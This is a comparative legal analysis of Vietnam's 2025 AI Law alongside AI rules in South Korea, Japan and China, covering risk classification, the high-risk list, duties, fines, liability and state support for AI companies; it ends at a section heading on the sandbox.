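# Vietnam's AI Law compared with the AI rules of China, South Korea and Japan

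## The four sets of rules and the disagreement about Vietnam's

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15 (the AI Law), covers the development, supply and use of AI systems. The National Assembly, Vietnam's legislature, passed it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. That made Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in effect, according to *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). Three East Asian countries already had national rules: China from August 2023, Japan from June 2025 and South Korea from January 2026. People usually classify the Vietnamese law by likening it to another country's, but they disagree on which one.

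The comparisons also repeatedly refer to the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, which sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Vietnam's drafters borrowed from it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's client note, traces much of the AI Law's conceptual framework to the EU Act. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026) is more reserved. It describes the terms as similar but identifies many discrepancies and several vague points that the government still had to settle.

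| Country and instrument | Legal form | Passed or issued | In force | Lead authority | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: AI Law | Statute, with a decree and a prime ministerial decision under it | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Developers, providers, deployers and users of AI in Vietnam, including foreign ones |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Statute | Passed 26 December 2024, promulgated 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it |
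| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Statute | Promulgated 4 June 2025 | 4 June 2025 in part, 1 September 2025 in full | AI Strategy Headquarters in the Cabinet | Mainly government; businesses must cooperate with its measures |
| China: Generative AI Measures | Administrative rules | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |

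### Vietnam: a law, a decree and a decision

The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It excludes AI activities exclusively for defence, security and ciphers. Most duties depend on a party's role. A developer builds or trains a system and controls its technical methods, a provider markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a vendor that licensed the model from a software studio, the hospital is the deployer, the vendor the provider and the studio the developer. One firm can hold all three roles. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer, though the law places some lighter duties on ordinary users.

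A foreign provider of a high-risk AI system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. A system is high-risk if it could significantly damage life, health, rights, public interests or national security. If the system also requires outside certification before use, the provider needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam.

About half of the 35 articles in Vietnam's AI Law leave details to the Government. In Vietnam, the National Assembly passes laws, the Government as a body issues decrees that fill them in, and the prime minister issues decisions on matters that a law or decree assigns to that office. These decrees and decisions have to stay within the law. For example, Article 13 of the AI Law requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements, before anyone puts the system into service. The Government works out the details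 by decree, and the prime minister decides which systems go on the high-risk list.

The Government's decree, Decree 142, took effect on 1 May 2026. The prime minister's list of 46 high-risk systems, Decision 33, followed on 15 August. The AI Law was therefore in force without its detailed rules for its first two months, and without the list for five and a half months. On 23 March Le reported that public comment on the drafts had closed and that the government had yet to release final versions. Assessments of the law made that spring were based on incomplete rules.

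The prime minister can keep updating the high-risk list without going back to the legislature, a power meant to stop the law becoming obsolete, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the state news agency. Nguyen Duc Lam, an adviser at the Institute of Policy Studies in Hanoi, gave Le the same reason for the law's breadth, but added that "whether we can actually catch up is another matter".

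The executive is responsible for all this. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads, other ministries handle AI in their own sectors, and provincial authorities act locally. Earlier proposals included an independent National AI Committee, but the drafters dropped it, according to VOV's *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

Much of the law also does not yet apply to systems that were already running when it took effect. Their providers and deployers have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The authorities can order that a system be stopped before then if they find it risks causing serious damage. In December 2026 the full duties therefore apply mainly to systems that entered service after 1 March 2026, and there is little enforcement practice to compare with South Korea's or China's.

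### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act is also a general statute with duties for companies. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it, or formally published it as law, on 21 January 2025. Choi gives both dates in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* and notes that the act merged 19 bills and passed with broad support from both parties during a crisis over martial law and the president's impeachment. Writers who call it a 2024 law are counting from the vote. The official English listing, KLRI (2025), uses the promulgation date, as does *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. "Framework Act" and "Basic Act" translate the same Korean term and refer to the same law.

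South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after promulgation, while companies in Vietnam had less than twelve weeks between the vote and the effective date. Like Vietnam's law, the South Korean act applies to foreign firms. CSET notes that those operating in the country must name a Korean representative to deal with the government.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, Act No. 53 of 2025, differs in that it mostly assigns tasks to the state, such as supporting research, building shared facilities and drawing up guidelines. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the official English version, has 28 articles in four chapters: general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and an AI headquarters. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every minister belongs to it. Businesses that develop, supply or use AI must cooperate with government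 measures, but the act has no fines for those that do not, according to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing trade. PPC Land dates the act's entry into force to 4 June 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* records that the chapters on the plan and the headquarters were to start later, within three months, and they did so on 1 September.

China, unlike the other three countries, has no single AI statute. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures) are departmental rules, which rank below laws. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that uses a model only in-house, or a bank whose system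 scores loan applicants without generating content for the public. Vietnam's law could cover both.

The Measures belong to a larger body of Chinese rules, however, which includes laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and separate rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Comparing the AI Law with the Measures alone would make China's regime seem much narrower than it is.

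### Changes up to December 2026

South Korea's act has changed the most of the four instruments, although its basic design remains the same. The National Assembly passed an amendment on 30 December 2025. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) explains that it merged nine bills and mostly gave a legal footing to initiatives the government had already announced. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* emphasizes AI in the public sector and access for vulnerable groups. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, which dates the vote to 31 December, adds that the amendment renamed and enlarged the presidential AI committee and introduced a definition of training data. The amended act, KLRI (2026), is numbered 21311 and dated 20 January 2026, two days before the whole law came into force.

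More changes to the AI Basic Act may follow. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on use of non-personal training* records a bill of 26 June 2026 to clarify the legal basis for training AI on non-personal data. The same tracker lists a bill of 8 July on labelling exemptions for editing tools and cultural products, and one of 27 July on varying the disclosure duties for generative AI. Ordinary users are more likely to notice the labelling and disclosure rules than any other part of the act.

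There is no sign that Vietnam has amended its AI Law. VOH's *Ngày 24/8, Quốc hội thông qua 8 Luật, 11 Nghị quyết* (2026), a broadcaster's account of the last day of an extraordinary session in August, lists changes to the laws on radio frequencies, telecommunications, electronic transactions and technology transfer, but not to the AI Law. The National Assembly passed another 38 laws in the session that ended on 21 November. VnExpress' *Những chính sách lớn vừa được Quốc hội thông qua* (2026) names land, housing, tax, investment, social security, justice and infrastructure as the main fields. With so many laws passed, one of them could still have made a minor change to the AI Law.

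The official English text of Japan's act lists no amendments, though the translation may be out of date. China's Measures are still called "interim" after more than three years. China has been discussing a comprehensive AI law for longer than Vietnam's has existed. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. China instead amended its Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026.

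### How Vietnam drafted its law

Vietnam moved much faster, and it already had some AI rules when it began. VietnamPlus' *Law on Digital Technology Industry, amended Law on Chemicals adopted* reported that the National Assembly had passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry on 14 June 2025, with 441 of 445 deputies in favour. The law covered semiconductors and digital assets, included a chapter on AI, and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026.

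By late August the government had asked the Ministry of Science and Technology for a separate AI law, and the ministry published a draft in late September, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*. The minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, had signed the proposal to the National Assembly by 10 November, according to Bảo Bình's *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (2025), and he presented the bill on 21 November. Deputies passed it on 10 December, with 429 of 434 voting in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025). Article 33 of the new law annulled the June law's AI chapter, which had been in force for two months according to the official dates, along with a few scattered clauses.

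The bill that Hung presented had four risk levels, with "unacceptable" at the top, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The final law has three, plus a separate article of prohibited acts. The September draft also covered general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, and Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations* found that this part borrowed heavily from the EU. The final law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to build and fund, and attaches no special duties to them.

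Companies, industry groups, research institutes and foreign experts could comment in several rounds, but some thought they had too little time. Wong Wai San of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told Le that the timelines were "insufficient for stakeholders to analyze the document rigorously". Trade groups have an interest in slower regulation, but the dates support the complaint, since the vote came barely eleven weeks after the first public draft.

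### Tran Van Son's claim and the three views

The best-known comparison of the finished law comes from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which drafted it. Tran Van Son, deputy director of the ministry's National Institute of Digital Technology and Digital Transformation, presented the law at the ministry's year-end press briefing on 31 December 2025, according to VietNamNet's *New AI law marks turning point for Vietnam's digital economy*. Hạo Thiên's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology* gives the fullest English version of his comparison. Son described the EU as strict and focused on safety, Japan as putting development first, and South Korea as combining the two but leaning towards encouragement. He said Vietnam had chosen a "harmonious approach", with a higher level of safety than South Korea's basic framework and strong conditions for development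 similar to Japan's.

Son did not mention China in the comparison as reported, perhaps because he was placing Vietnam among the few jurisdictions with a dedicated AI law, and China does not have one. Still, the official account of where Vietnam stands omits the neighbour whose political system is closest to its own. PPC Land's comparison also leaves out China and sets Vietnam beside South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

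Son's sentence contains two of the three views that need testing. One is that the AI Law protects people more strictly than South Korea's law does. Son did not say how he measured "safety", and the comparison could come out differently depending on whether it considers the systems covered, the checks before launch, the penalties or the compensation for people harmed. He spoke four months before Decree 142 took effect, so he can only have meant the statute and whatever rules he expected to follow under it.

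The other is that the law promotes industry as Japan's does. Nguyen Duc Lam partly supports this, telling Le that the law "offers quite a lot of support to SMEs" (small and medium-sized businesses). But Vietnamese technology companies worried that the high-risk criteria would delay their products and burden startups with paperwork. Of the four laws PPC Land compared, it considers Japan's the most permissive and Vietnam's the most complex to operate under. If Son is right, the two laws must be alike in what the state offers companies, because Vietnam's clearly requires more of them than Japan's does.

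The third view, that the law gives the state control over AI similar to China's, has no advocate of Son's standing. Le comes closest, with an article whose headline includes the phrase "tight state control". The lawyers Thu Minh Le and Alex Do, quoted in the article, argue that the prohibitions are deliberately broad and give local authorities "extensive enforcement powers" and room for flexible interpretation later. But they were contrasting Vietnam with the EU, which has a more detailed list of banned uses. Neither they nor the journalist compared Vietnam with China, so that comparison needs separate evidence. Broad prohibitions give officials discretion, but China's system also involves reviewing and registering certain public AI services.

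## Vietnam and South Korea: risk categories, duties and penalties

Tran Van Son claims that Vietnam chose a higher level of safety than South Korea, which is true for the systems on Vietnam's high-risk list. Providers must check these systems against legal requirements before release, and deployers must compensate people harmed by them even if nobody broke a rule. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires neither. But Vietnam's list leaves out whole fields that South Korea covers, such as hiring, and Vietnam has no special rules for the most powerful AI models.

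### The EU's influence on both laws

The two laws look alike partly because both put heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, as the EU AI Act does. Baker McKenzie calls Vietnam's law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to shape laws elsewhere. Rajah & Tann Asia takes a similar view. In *Vietnam's AI law now in force*, Aw, Pham and O'Leary agree that the law's concepts draw partly on European ones, but they also point to domestic priorities, including more state oversight of new technologies to protect Vietnam's data sovereignty.

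These lawyers were writing only about Vietnam, but South Korea also appears to have borrowed from the EU. Its act has a category for AI in sensitive fields, transparency duties for generative AI and a threshold for very powerful AI, all of which have counterparts in the EU Act. But South Korea left out two of the EU's strictest elements, the list of banned uses and the compulsory conformity assessment before release. Vietnam adopted its own versions of both, so its law is closer to the European model on these two points.

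### Vietnam's procedure before and after release

The provider first classifies the system as high, medium or low risk. Under the AI Law, a medium-risk system is one that could confuse or manipulate people because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Anything below that is low-risk. A provider that cannot determine the level may ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), Decree 142 is designed to avoid over-classification. For example, internal tools, office-support software and AI for games or films may fall outside the high- and medium-risk categories.

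The provider of a medium-risk or high-risk system then prepares a dossier describing the system, its purpose, the setting, the people it affects, the main input data and the measures against risk. Providers generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. If they have already written an impact assessment under Vietnam's data protection rules, they can use it in place of the dossier or as part of it.

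The provider then notifies the ministry of the classification through an online portal, which automatically returns an identification code and a confirmation. The notification is a declaration, not a licence application. If inspectors later find that the declaration was wrong or dishonest, the authorities can demand a new classification or suspend the system. Providers of low-risk systems do not have to notify anyone.

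The notification duty applied for almost six months before the portal existed. Tilleke & Gibbins noted in June that the ministry had not announced any other formal way to submit a notice. The portal opened on 28 August, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government newspaper Báo Chính phủ.

High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment before they enter service, and another after any significant change. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, operating logs, human oversight and transparency. An outside body must assess some systems. Providers can assess the rest themselves or hire an assessor, but they remain responsible for the result.

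Once the system is in use, the provider must keep its risk management up to date, and the deployer must use the system only for its intended purpose, monitor it and make sure that a person can intervene. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically and supervise medium-risk ones through reports, sample tests or independent assessments. A public agency that runs a high-risk system must also write an impact assessment and publish it without secrets or personal data.

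Incident reporting applies at every risk level. A system's provider and deployer must send a preliminary report if it causes, for example, a death, serious harm to health, major property damage or disruption of essential services. The report is due within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days if it is not. They must also preserve the logs and follow up within 15 days. Cybersecurity or data protection law may require a separate report on the same event.

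### South Korea's duties for high-impact AI

Under South Korea's act, AI is high-impact if it is used in one of the listed fields and could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The operator, a company that develops AI or offers products and services using it, must review beforehand whether its system qualifies, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for confirmation.

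In South Korea, an operator of high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product relies on it. The operator must also have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, human supervision and documents showing that these are in place. It does not have to notify the ministry before release or pass a conformity assessment. Under the act, operators need only make an effort to assess the impact on people's basic rights. Vietnam sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but the South Korean act has no general deadline.

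South Korea requires fuller explanations than Vietnam. As far as is technically possible, operators must be able to explain a system's result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train it. Vietnam considered a similar duty in a draft of 10 October 2025, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), which would have let people affected by a high-risk system's decision request a reasonable explanation of how the system reached it. The final law instead requires public information "at a functional description level", along with operating methods and risk warnings. A rejected applicant might learn from this how the system works in general, but not why it rejected them.

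### How Decision 33 narrows the high-risk category

The AI Law's definition of high risk could cover a great many systems, but the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the category much smaller. Its 46 entries fall into six sectors: transport (31), ethnic affairs and religion (7), education (3), health care (2), banking (2) and judicial proceedings (1). Twenty-five of the transport entries, more than half of the whole list, concern aviation.

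Most entries also have conditions. For example, a system that allocates take-off and landing slots is high-risk only at international airports with more than five million passengers a year, and only if no coordinator reviews its decisions. Many of the other entries apply only where the AI acts without a person's approval. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) stresses that a system has to match the specific description, not just be in a listed sector.

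Only six of the 46 entries require certification by an outside body. Four are in ethnic affairs and religion: systems that make final decisions on who qualifies for ethnic policies, cut off benefits on suspicion of fraud, distribute public money, or infer people's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. The other two are surgical robots that treat patients without a clinician confirming each adjustment, and large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases.

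Providers of the remaining 40 kinds of system can assess their own systems, including those that steer aircraft away from collisions, though aviation has its own certification rules. The strictest part of Vietnam's procedure therefore applies mainly to software that government agencies would use.

The high-risk duties apply only to systems on the list, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). This is a law firm's interpretation, and Article 9 of the AI Law defines high risk without mentioning a list. But Article 13 requires the prime minister to issue "the List of high-risk AI systems", which supports the firm's reading. If the firm is right, software that screens job applicants is not high-risk in Vietnam, however much it could harm their prospects. It might even be low-risk, provided that applicants know they are dealing with AI.

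| Field | South Korea's high-impact category | Vietnam's high-risk list |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Covered | No entry |
| Loans | Loan screening | Final decisions without a credit officer, above a set loan size |
| Health care | Provision of health care, and medical devices | Surgical robots |
| Education | Student assessment from early childhood to secondary school | Official exams and rankings, some behaviour monitoring, and self-study content from uncontrolled data |
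| Transport | Main operation of vehicles, facilities and systems | 31 entries, 25 of them on aviation |
| Energy and nuclear safety | Covered | No general entry |
| Drinking water | Production | Automated control of water supply infrastructure |
| Biometrics | Analysis for criminal investigation or arrest | Public-interest civil cases, and automated enforcement at transport hubs |
| Government decisions | Decisions that affect the public, such as eligibility for services | Ethnic and religious affairs, and some decisions on permits and licences in the construction ministry's field |

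As of December 2026, South Korea's category covers far more of the decisions that ordinary people are likely to face than Vietnam's does. However, Vietnam's education entries, for example, include systems that track students' gaze or emotions, which South Korea's wording on student assessment may not cover.

### A bank's loan-approval system

Under Decision 33, a bank's system that scores applicants and approves or refuses their loans is high-risk only if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan reaches a size set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank.

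If so, the bank is both provider and deployer. It has to prepare the dossier, notify the ministry, do its own assessment or hire an assessor, and keep the system under human oversight. If a credit officer independently approves each loan, the system is not high-risk. That gives banks a good reason to keep people involved, though an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may not add much protection. Small loans are outside the high-risk category even when fully automated, and these loans may matter most to poorer applicants.

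In South Korea, the same system would fall in a field listed in the AI Basic Act. The act sets no minimum loan size and does not require the decision to be fully automated. If the system is high-impact, its operator must provide applicants with the notice, safeguards and explanation described above.

The difference may be smaller in practice. The South Korean ministry's guidance considers whether a person takes part in the final decision, so a bank whose loan officers help make that decision could argue that its system is not high-impact. The South Korean act also has no close equivalent to Vietnam's deployer category. A bank that only uses a vendor's tool may count as a user, which would leave most of the duties with the vendor.

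China's Generative AI Measures do not cover such a system, but its Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no high-risk category and sets no specific duties for such a system.

### Very powerful models

South Korea also imposes safety duties based on the computing power used to train an AI system, whatever the system's use. The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform. This is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The decree also sets other criteria, so computing power alone does not determine which systems qualify. Developers of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to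 the ministry.

Vietnam nearly adopted similar rules. The 10 October draft would have required all providers of general-purpose models to assess risks, publish basic information about the models' capabilities and limits, and give technical information to companies building on them. It would have exempted open-source models from some of these duties unless they posed a systemic risk.

Under the draft, a model would have counted as a systemic risk if it had a wide impact, if it exceeded a technical threshold that the Government would set later, or if the proposed National AI Committee designated it. Its provider would have had to keep the model secure and run standardised evaluations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model fail. Providers of models that met either of the first two criteria would also have had to notify the authorities before release. The authorities could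 have suspended a model or banned it from the Vietnamese market.

None of this is in the final law. Decree 142 confirms the change, since its classification rules apply to AI systems, and to a model only when it is a component of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. A chatbot's provider in Vietnam therefore has to classify the chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model does not have to classify the model. A general-purpose chatbot is not on Decision 33's list, so it would probably be medium-risk at most. South Korea's law is stricter on powerful models.

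### Foreign companies

Both laws apply to foreign companies. South Korea's act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. Vietnam's October draft had similar wording, but the final law refers to foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam". Aw and colleagues still describe the law as having extraterritorial reach, and a foreign company that offers a service to Vietnamese customers would find it hard to argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

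The countries also differ on who needs a local representative. South Korea bases the duty mainly on size. Under the enforcement decree, a foreign operator without a Korean office must appoint a representative if its total annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or it averages at least a million daily users in South Korea. Vietnam's rules depend on risk, and only systems that need outside certification face the stricter requirement of a commercial presence or an authorised representative.

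A small foreign maker of autonomous surgical robots could therefore need a representative in Vietnam but not in South Korea, while the reverse could be true for the foreign provider of a popular chatbot. Vietnam's stricter requirement is likely to apply to few companies, because only six kinds of system need outside certification. The October draft went much further, requiring a legal entity or agent for every foreign high-risk provider and a representative or contact point even for medium-risk systems. Tilleke & Gibbins notes that Decree 142 does not clarify how the final rule applies to services provided from abroad.

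### Grace periods and fines

As of December 2026, no listed high-risk system has reached its deadline to comply with Vietnam's high-risk duties. The AI Law gives extra time only to systems that were running before 1 March 2026, but Decision 33 also gives it to later systems. Listed systems that entered service before 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. Listed systems that enter service in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector.

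A system launched later can have an earlier deadline. The Hanoi bank has until September 2027 to comply if it launched its loan system in July 2026, but only until March 2027 if it launched in September 2026.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, but the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Fines of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) apply to three failures: not telling users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, not appointing a required representative, and not obeying an order to stop or correct a violation. An operator with no risk management plan would therefore get an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order. For a large technology company, the order is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

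Vietnam's AI Law sets no maximum fine. Article 29 provides for administrative penalties, criminal liability and compensation, and leaves the administrative penalties to a government decree. As of early December 2026, the Government does not appear to have issued a decree specifically for the AI Law.

The closest candidate is Decree 401, which covers violations in the digital technology industry and takes effect on 22 December, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). It sets maximum fines of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million for organisations, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The higher figure is well under half of South Korea's maximum fine.

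It is unclear whether Decree 401 covers breaches of the AI Law. Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) lists penalties for AI violations among its keywords. But Báo Chính phủ describes offences that concern the wider industry, such as failing to supply data to its national database or deliberately obstructing lawful software development. The AI Law also removed the AI chapter from the Law on Digital Technology Industry, so that law's penalties are unlikely to include AI fines. Companies that misuse personal data could face penalties under Decree 330, which Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 330* (2026) describes as covering cybersecurity and data protection.

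Without a clear scale of fines, it is too early to say that Vietnam punishes violations more harshly than South Korea.

### Who pays for the damage

Two law firms disagree about when Vietnam's AI Law requires compensation. Baker McKenzie calls the law's approach "fault-based", which would normally mean that someone pays only if they did something wrong. But Tilleke & Gibbins describes "strict liability for damages even when the provider is fully compliant".

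Article 29(2) of the AI Law mostly adopts strict liability, but for the deployer rather than the provider. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. This duty does not apply if the victim caused the damage entirely and intentionally, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. The deployer can then recover the compensation from the provider or developer, but only if they have agreed to this.

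Fault does matter in the article's rule on hijacked systems. A third party that hijacks a system has to pay, and the deployer or provider shares the liability only if it was at fault in letting the intrusion happen. Baker McKenzie's label fits this rule, but not the one for high-risk systems that cause damage in ordinary use.

If an autonomous surgical robot injures a patient, for example, the hospital has to pay even if it followed every rule. It can recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract allows it, so the hospital would need to negotiate that clause before buying the robot. The law also encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance.

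South Korea's AI Basic Act has no compensation rule, so an injured patient there would have to rely on general civil law, which usually requires proof of fault, or on product liability law if the robot was defective. Vietnam's rule is much more favourable to victims, but if Tilleke & Gibbins is right about the list, it helps only those harmed by one of the 46 kinds of system.

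## Vietnam and Japan: promoting AI and regulating it

Tran Van Son also claims that Vietnam promotes AI as strongly as Japan does. This is truer of the AI Law's text than of its results so far. The law lists more kinds of help for companies than Japan's AI Promotion Act does, but Japan has approved a plan with a large public budget, while Vietnam's biggest promise, a national AI fund, is in doubt. Japan also encourages companies by adding almost no new duties, while Vietnam adds more.

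### How Japan's act works

The AI Strategy Headquarters, a body of ministers chaired by the prime minister, drafts a national plan, which the cabinet decides on and the prime minister publishes. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from public bodies and, if it finds this "particularly necessary", ask anyone else to cooperate. It has also set up a council of about forty officials and a team of academic experts, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*.

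The headquarters first met in September 2025. The government issued guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December and approved the AI Basic Plan on 23 December, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide. The plan's centrepiece is a commitment to invest 1 trillion yen (about 6.3 billion US dollars) of public money over five years, starting in fiscal year 2026, according to *Building trust in the algorithm*, a regional survey by law firms.

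Under Article 7, businesses should "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local measures. The act has no fines for companies that do neither. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* links this preference for voluntary action to the Japanese government's view that rigid rules made in advance soon become obsolete and may hinder innovation. Vietnam's drafters had the same worry but still chose binding duties.

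### Guidance instead of fines

Article 16 of Japan's act requires the government to analyse cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and to consider what to do about them. The government then gives guidance, advice or information to companies, research institutes and others, or takes "other necessary measures" (Japanese Law Translation's wording). The article does not let officials search a company's offices, demand its records or order it to withdraw a product.

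Chambers adds that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. The act does not mention naming companies, so this power presumably comes from its general wording about information and other measures.

If an app let teenagers make fake nude pictures of their classmates, the Japanese government could study the cases and advise the developer to block such requests. If Chambers is right, it could also publicly name a developer that refused. Any punishment would have to come from another law.

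It is unclear whether the government has used Article 16 against a particular company. It may have done so when it asked OpenAI to address copyright concerns about Sora, a video generator. Godsoe and Terada report the request but do not link it to Article 16, and Japanese ministries often make such requests informally, without relying on a specific power.

Other Japanese laws still apply to AI, including those on personal information, copyright, product liability and competition. In January 2026 the data protection commission proposed the first administrative fines under the privacy law. Godsoe and Terada expect that courts may increasingly treat compliance with the voluntary guidelines as evidence of reasonable care. A company that ignored them could then find it harder to defend against a negligence claim.

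### What Vietnam offers companies

Vietnam's National Assembly promised AI companies the "highest incentives" available under the country's laws on science, investment and technology. The AI Law also sets out specific kinds of support.

| Measure | What the AI Law promises | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Development Fund | Money for infrastructure, core technology, companies and training | In doubt since June |
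| Computing vouchers | Help for startups, small firms and research groups to use computing power, data, language models and testing services | Rules in force, no sign of vouchers in use |
| Assessment costs | Help for startups and small firms with conformity assessments, plus free templates, tools and training | Promised in the law, with few firms likely to need it yet |
| AI clusters | Priority access to national infrastructure, at preferential cost, for members of recognised networks | Planned |
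| Procurement preference | Priority for AI products and services in public purchasing | Rules in force |
| Regulatory sandbox | Supervised trials with lighter legal duties | Rules in force |

Decree 142 covers both vouchers and clusters (VCI Legal, *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142*, 2026). Its procurement rules took effect on 1 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines concerning public procurement access in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These rules favour AI in areas such as digital government and public services (Viet Law, *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*).

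Japan also uses public purchasing to influence the market, but its guidelines focus on supplier quality. Godsoe and Terada describe a check sheet that rates AI suppliers on governance, data handling, output quality and risk management.

Help with assessment costs may benefit few startups. Only providers of the 46 kinds of system in Decision 33 need a conformity assessment, and few startups are likely to build software for aviation or surgical robots.

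### The fund and the first grants

In a March 2026 plan, the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology to set up the National AI Development Fund during 2026 and 2027 (Doan, 2026, *National Artificial Intelligence Development Fund to be established*). The ministry's draft decree proposed 30 trillion dong (about 1.2 billion US dollars) from the state budget, starting with 1 trillion, and would have allowed grants to cover up to 70% of a project's cost (Hạ Chi, 2026, *Vietnam plans $1.2 bln National AI Development Fund*). The proposed total was less than a fifth of Japan's commitment, but Vietnam's economy is much smaller.

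The ministry then changed its mind and proposed consulting the Government again, this time on not creating a new fund. Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung backed the proposal on 17 June and asked the ministry to study how existing funds could serve the same purpose, according to *Do not establish new artificial intelligence funds, take advantage of existing funds* (Vân Trường, 2026).

Article 22 of the AI Law still provides for a national AI fund. The meeting reported in Hạ Chi's *Không thành lập Quỹ trí tuệ nhân tạo quốc gia mới* ("No new national AI fund", 2026) only set a direction against creating it, though the headline sounds final. It is unclear whether the Government has made a final decision since.

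Vietnam's National Technology Innovation Fund (NATIF), an existing state fund, has started offering money for AI. In September it invited applications for grants of up to 3 billion dong (about 117,500 dollars) for projects lasting no more than 12 months, according to Viet Nam News' *NATIF offers grants of up to VNĐ3b for AI innovation in 2026* (2026). It planned to sign contracts for about 15 projects in 2026 and then around 50 a year, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam offers up to $150,000 to accelerate enterprise AI adoption* (2026).

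NATIF pays at most half of a project's cost, in three stages. A company gets 20% of the grant once it has defined the problem and prepared its data, 30% once it has developed the model, and the remaining 50% once the system is in use and the company has measured its benefits. Applications closed on 10 October, so companies cannot have received much of this money by early December.

Even if all 15 projects received the maximum, they would get 45 billion dong in total, less than 5% of the first instalment planned for the national fund. NATIF runs the programme under Vietnam's science and innovation laws, so the programme might well have existed without the AI Law.

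### The sandbox

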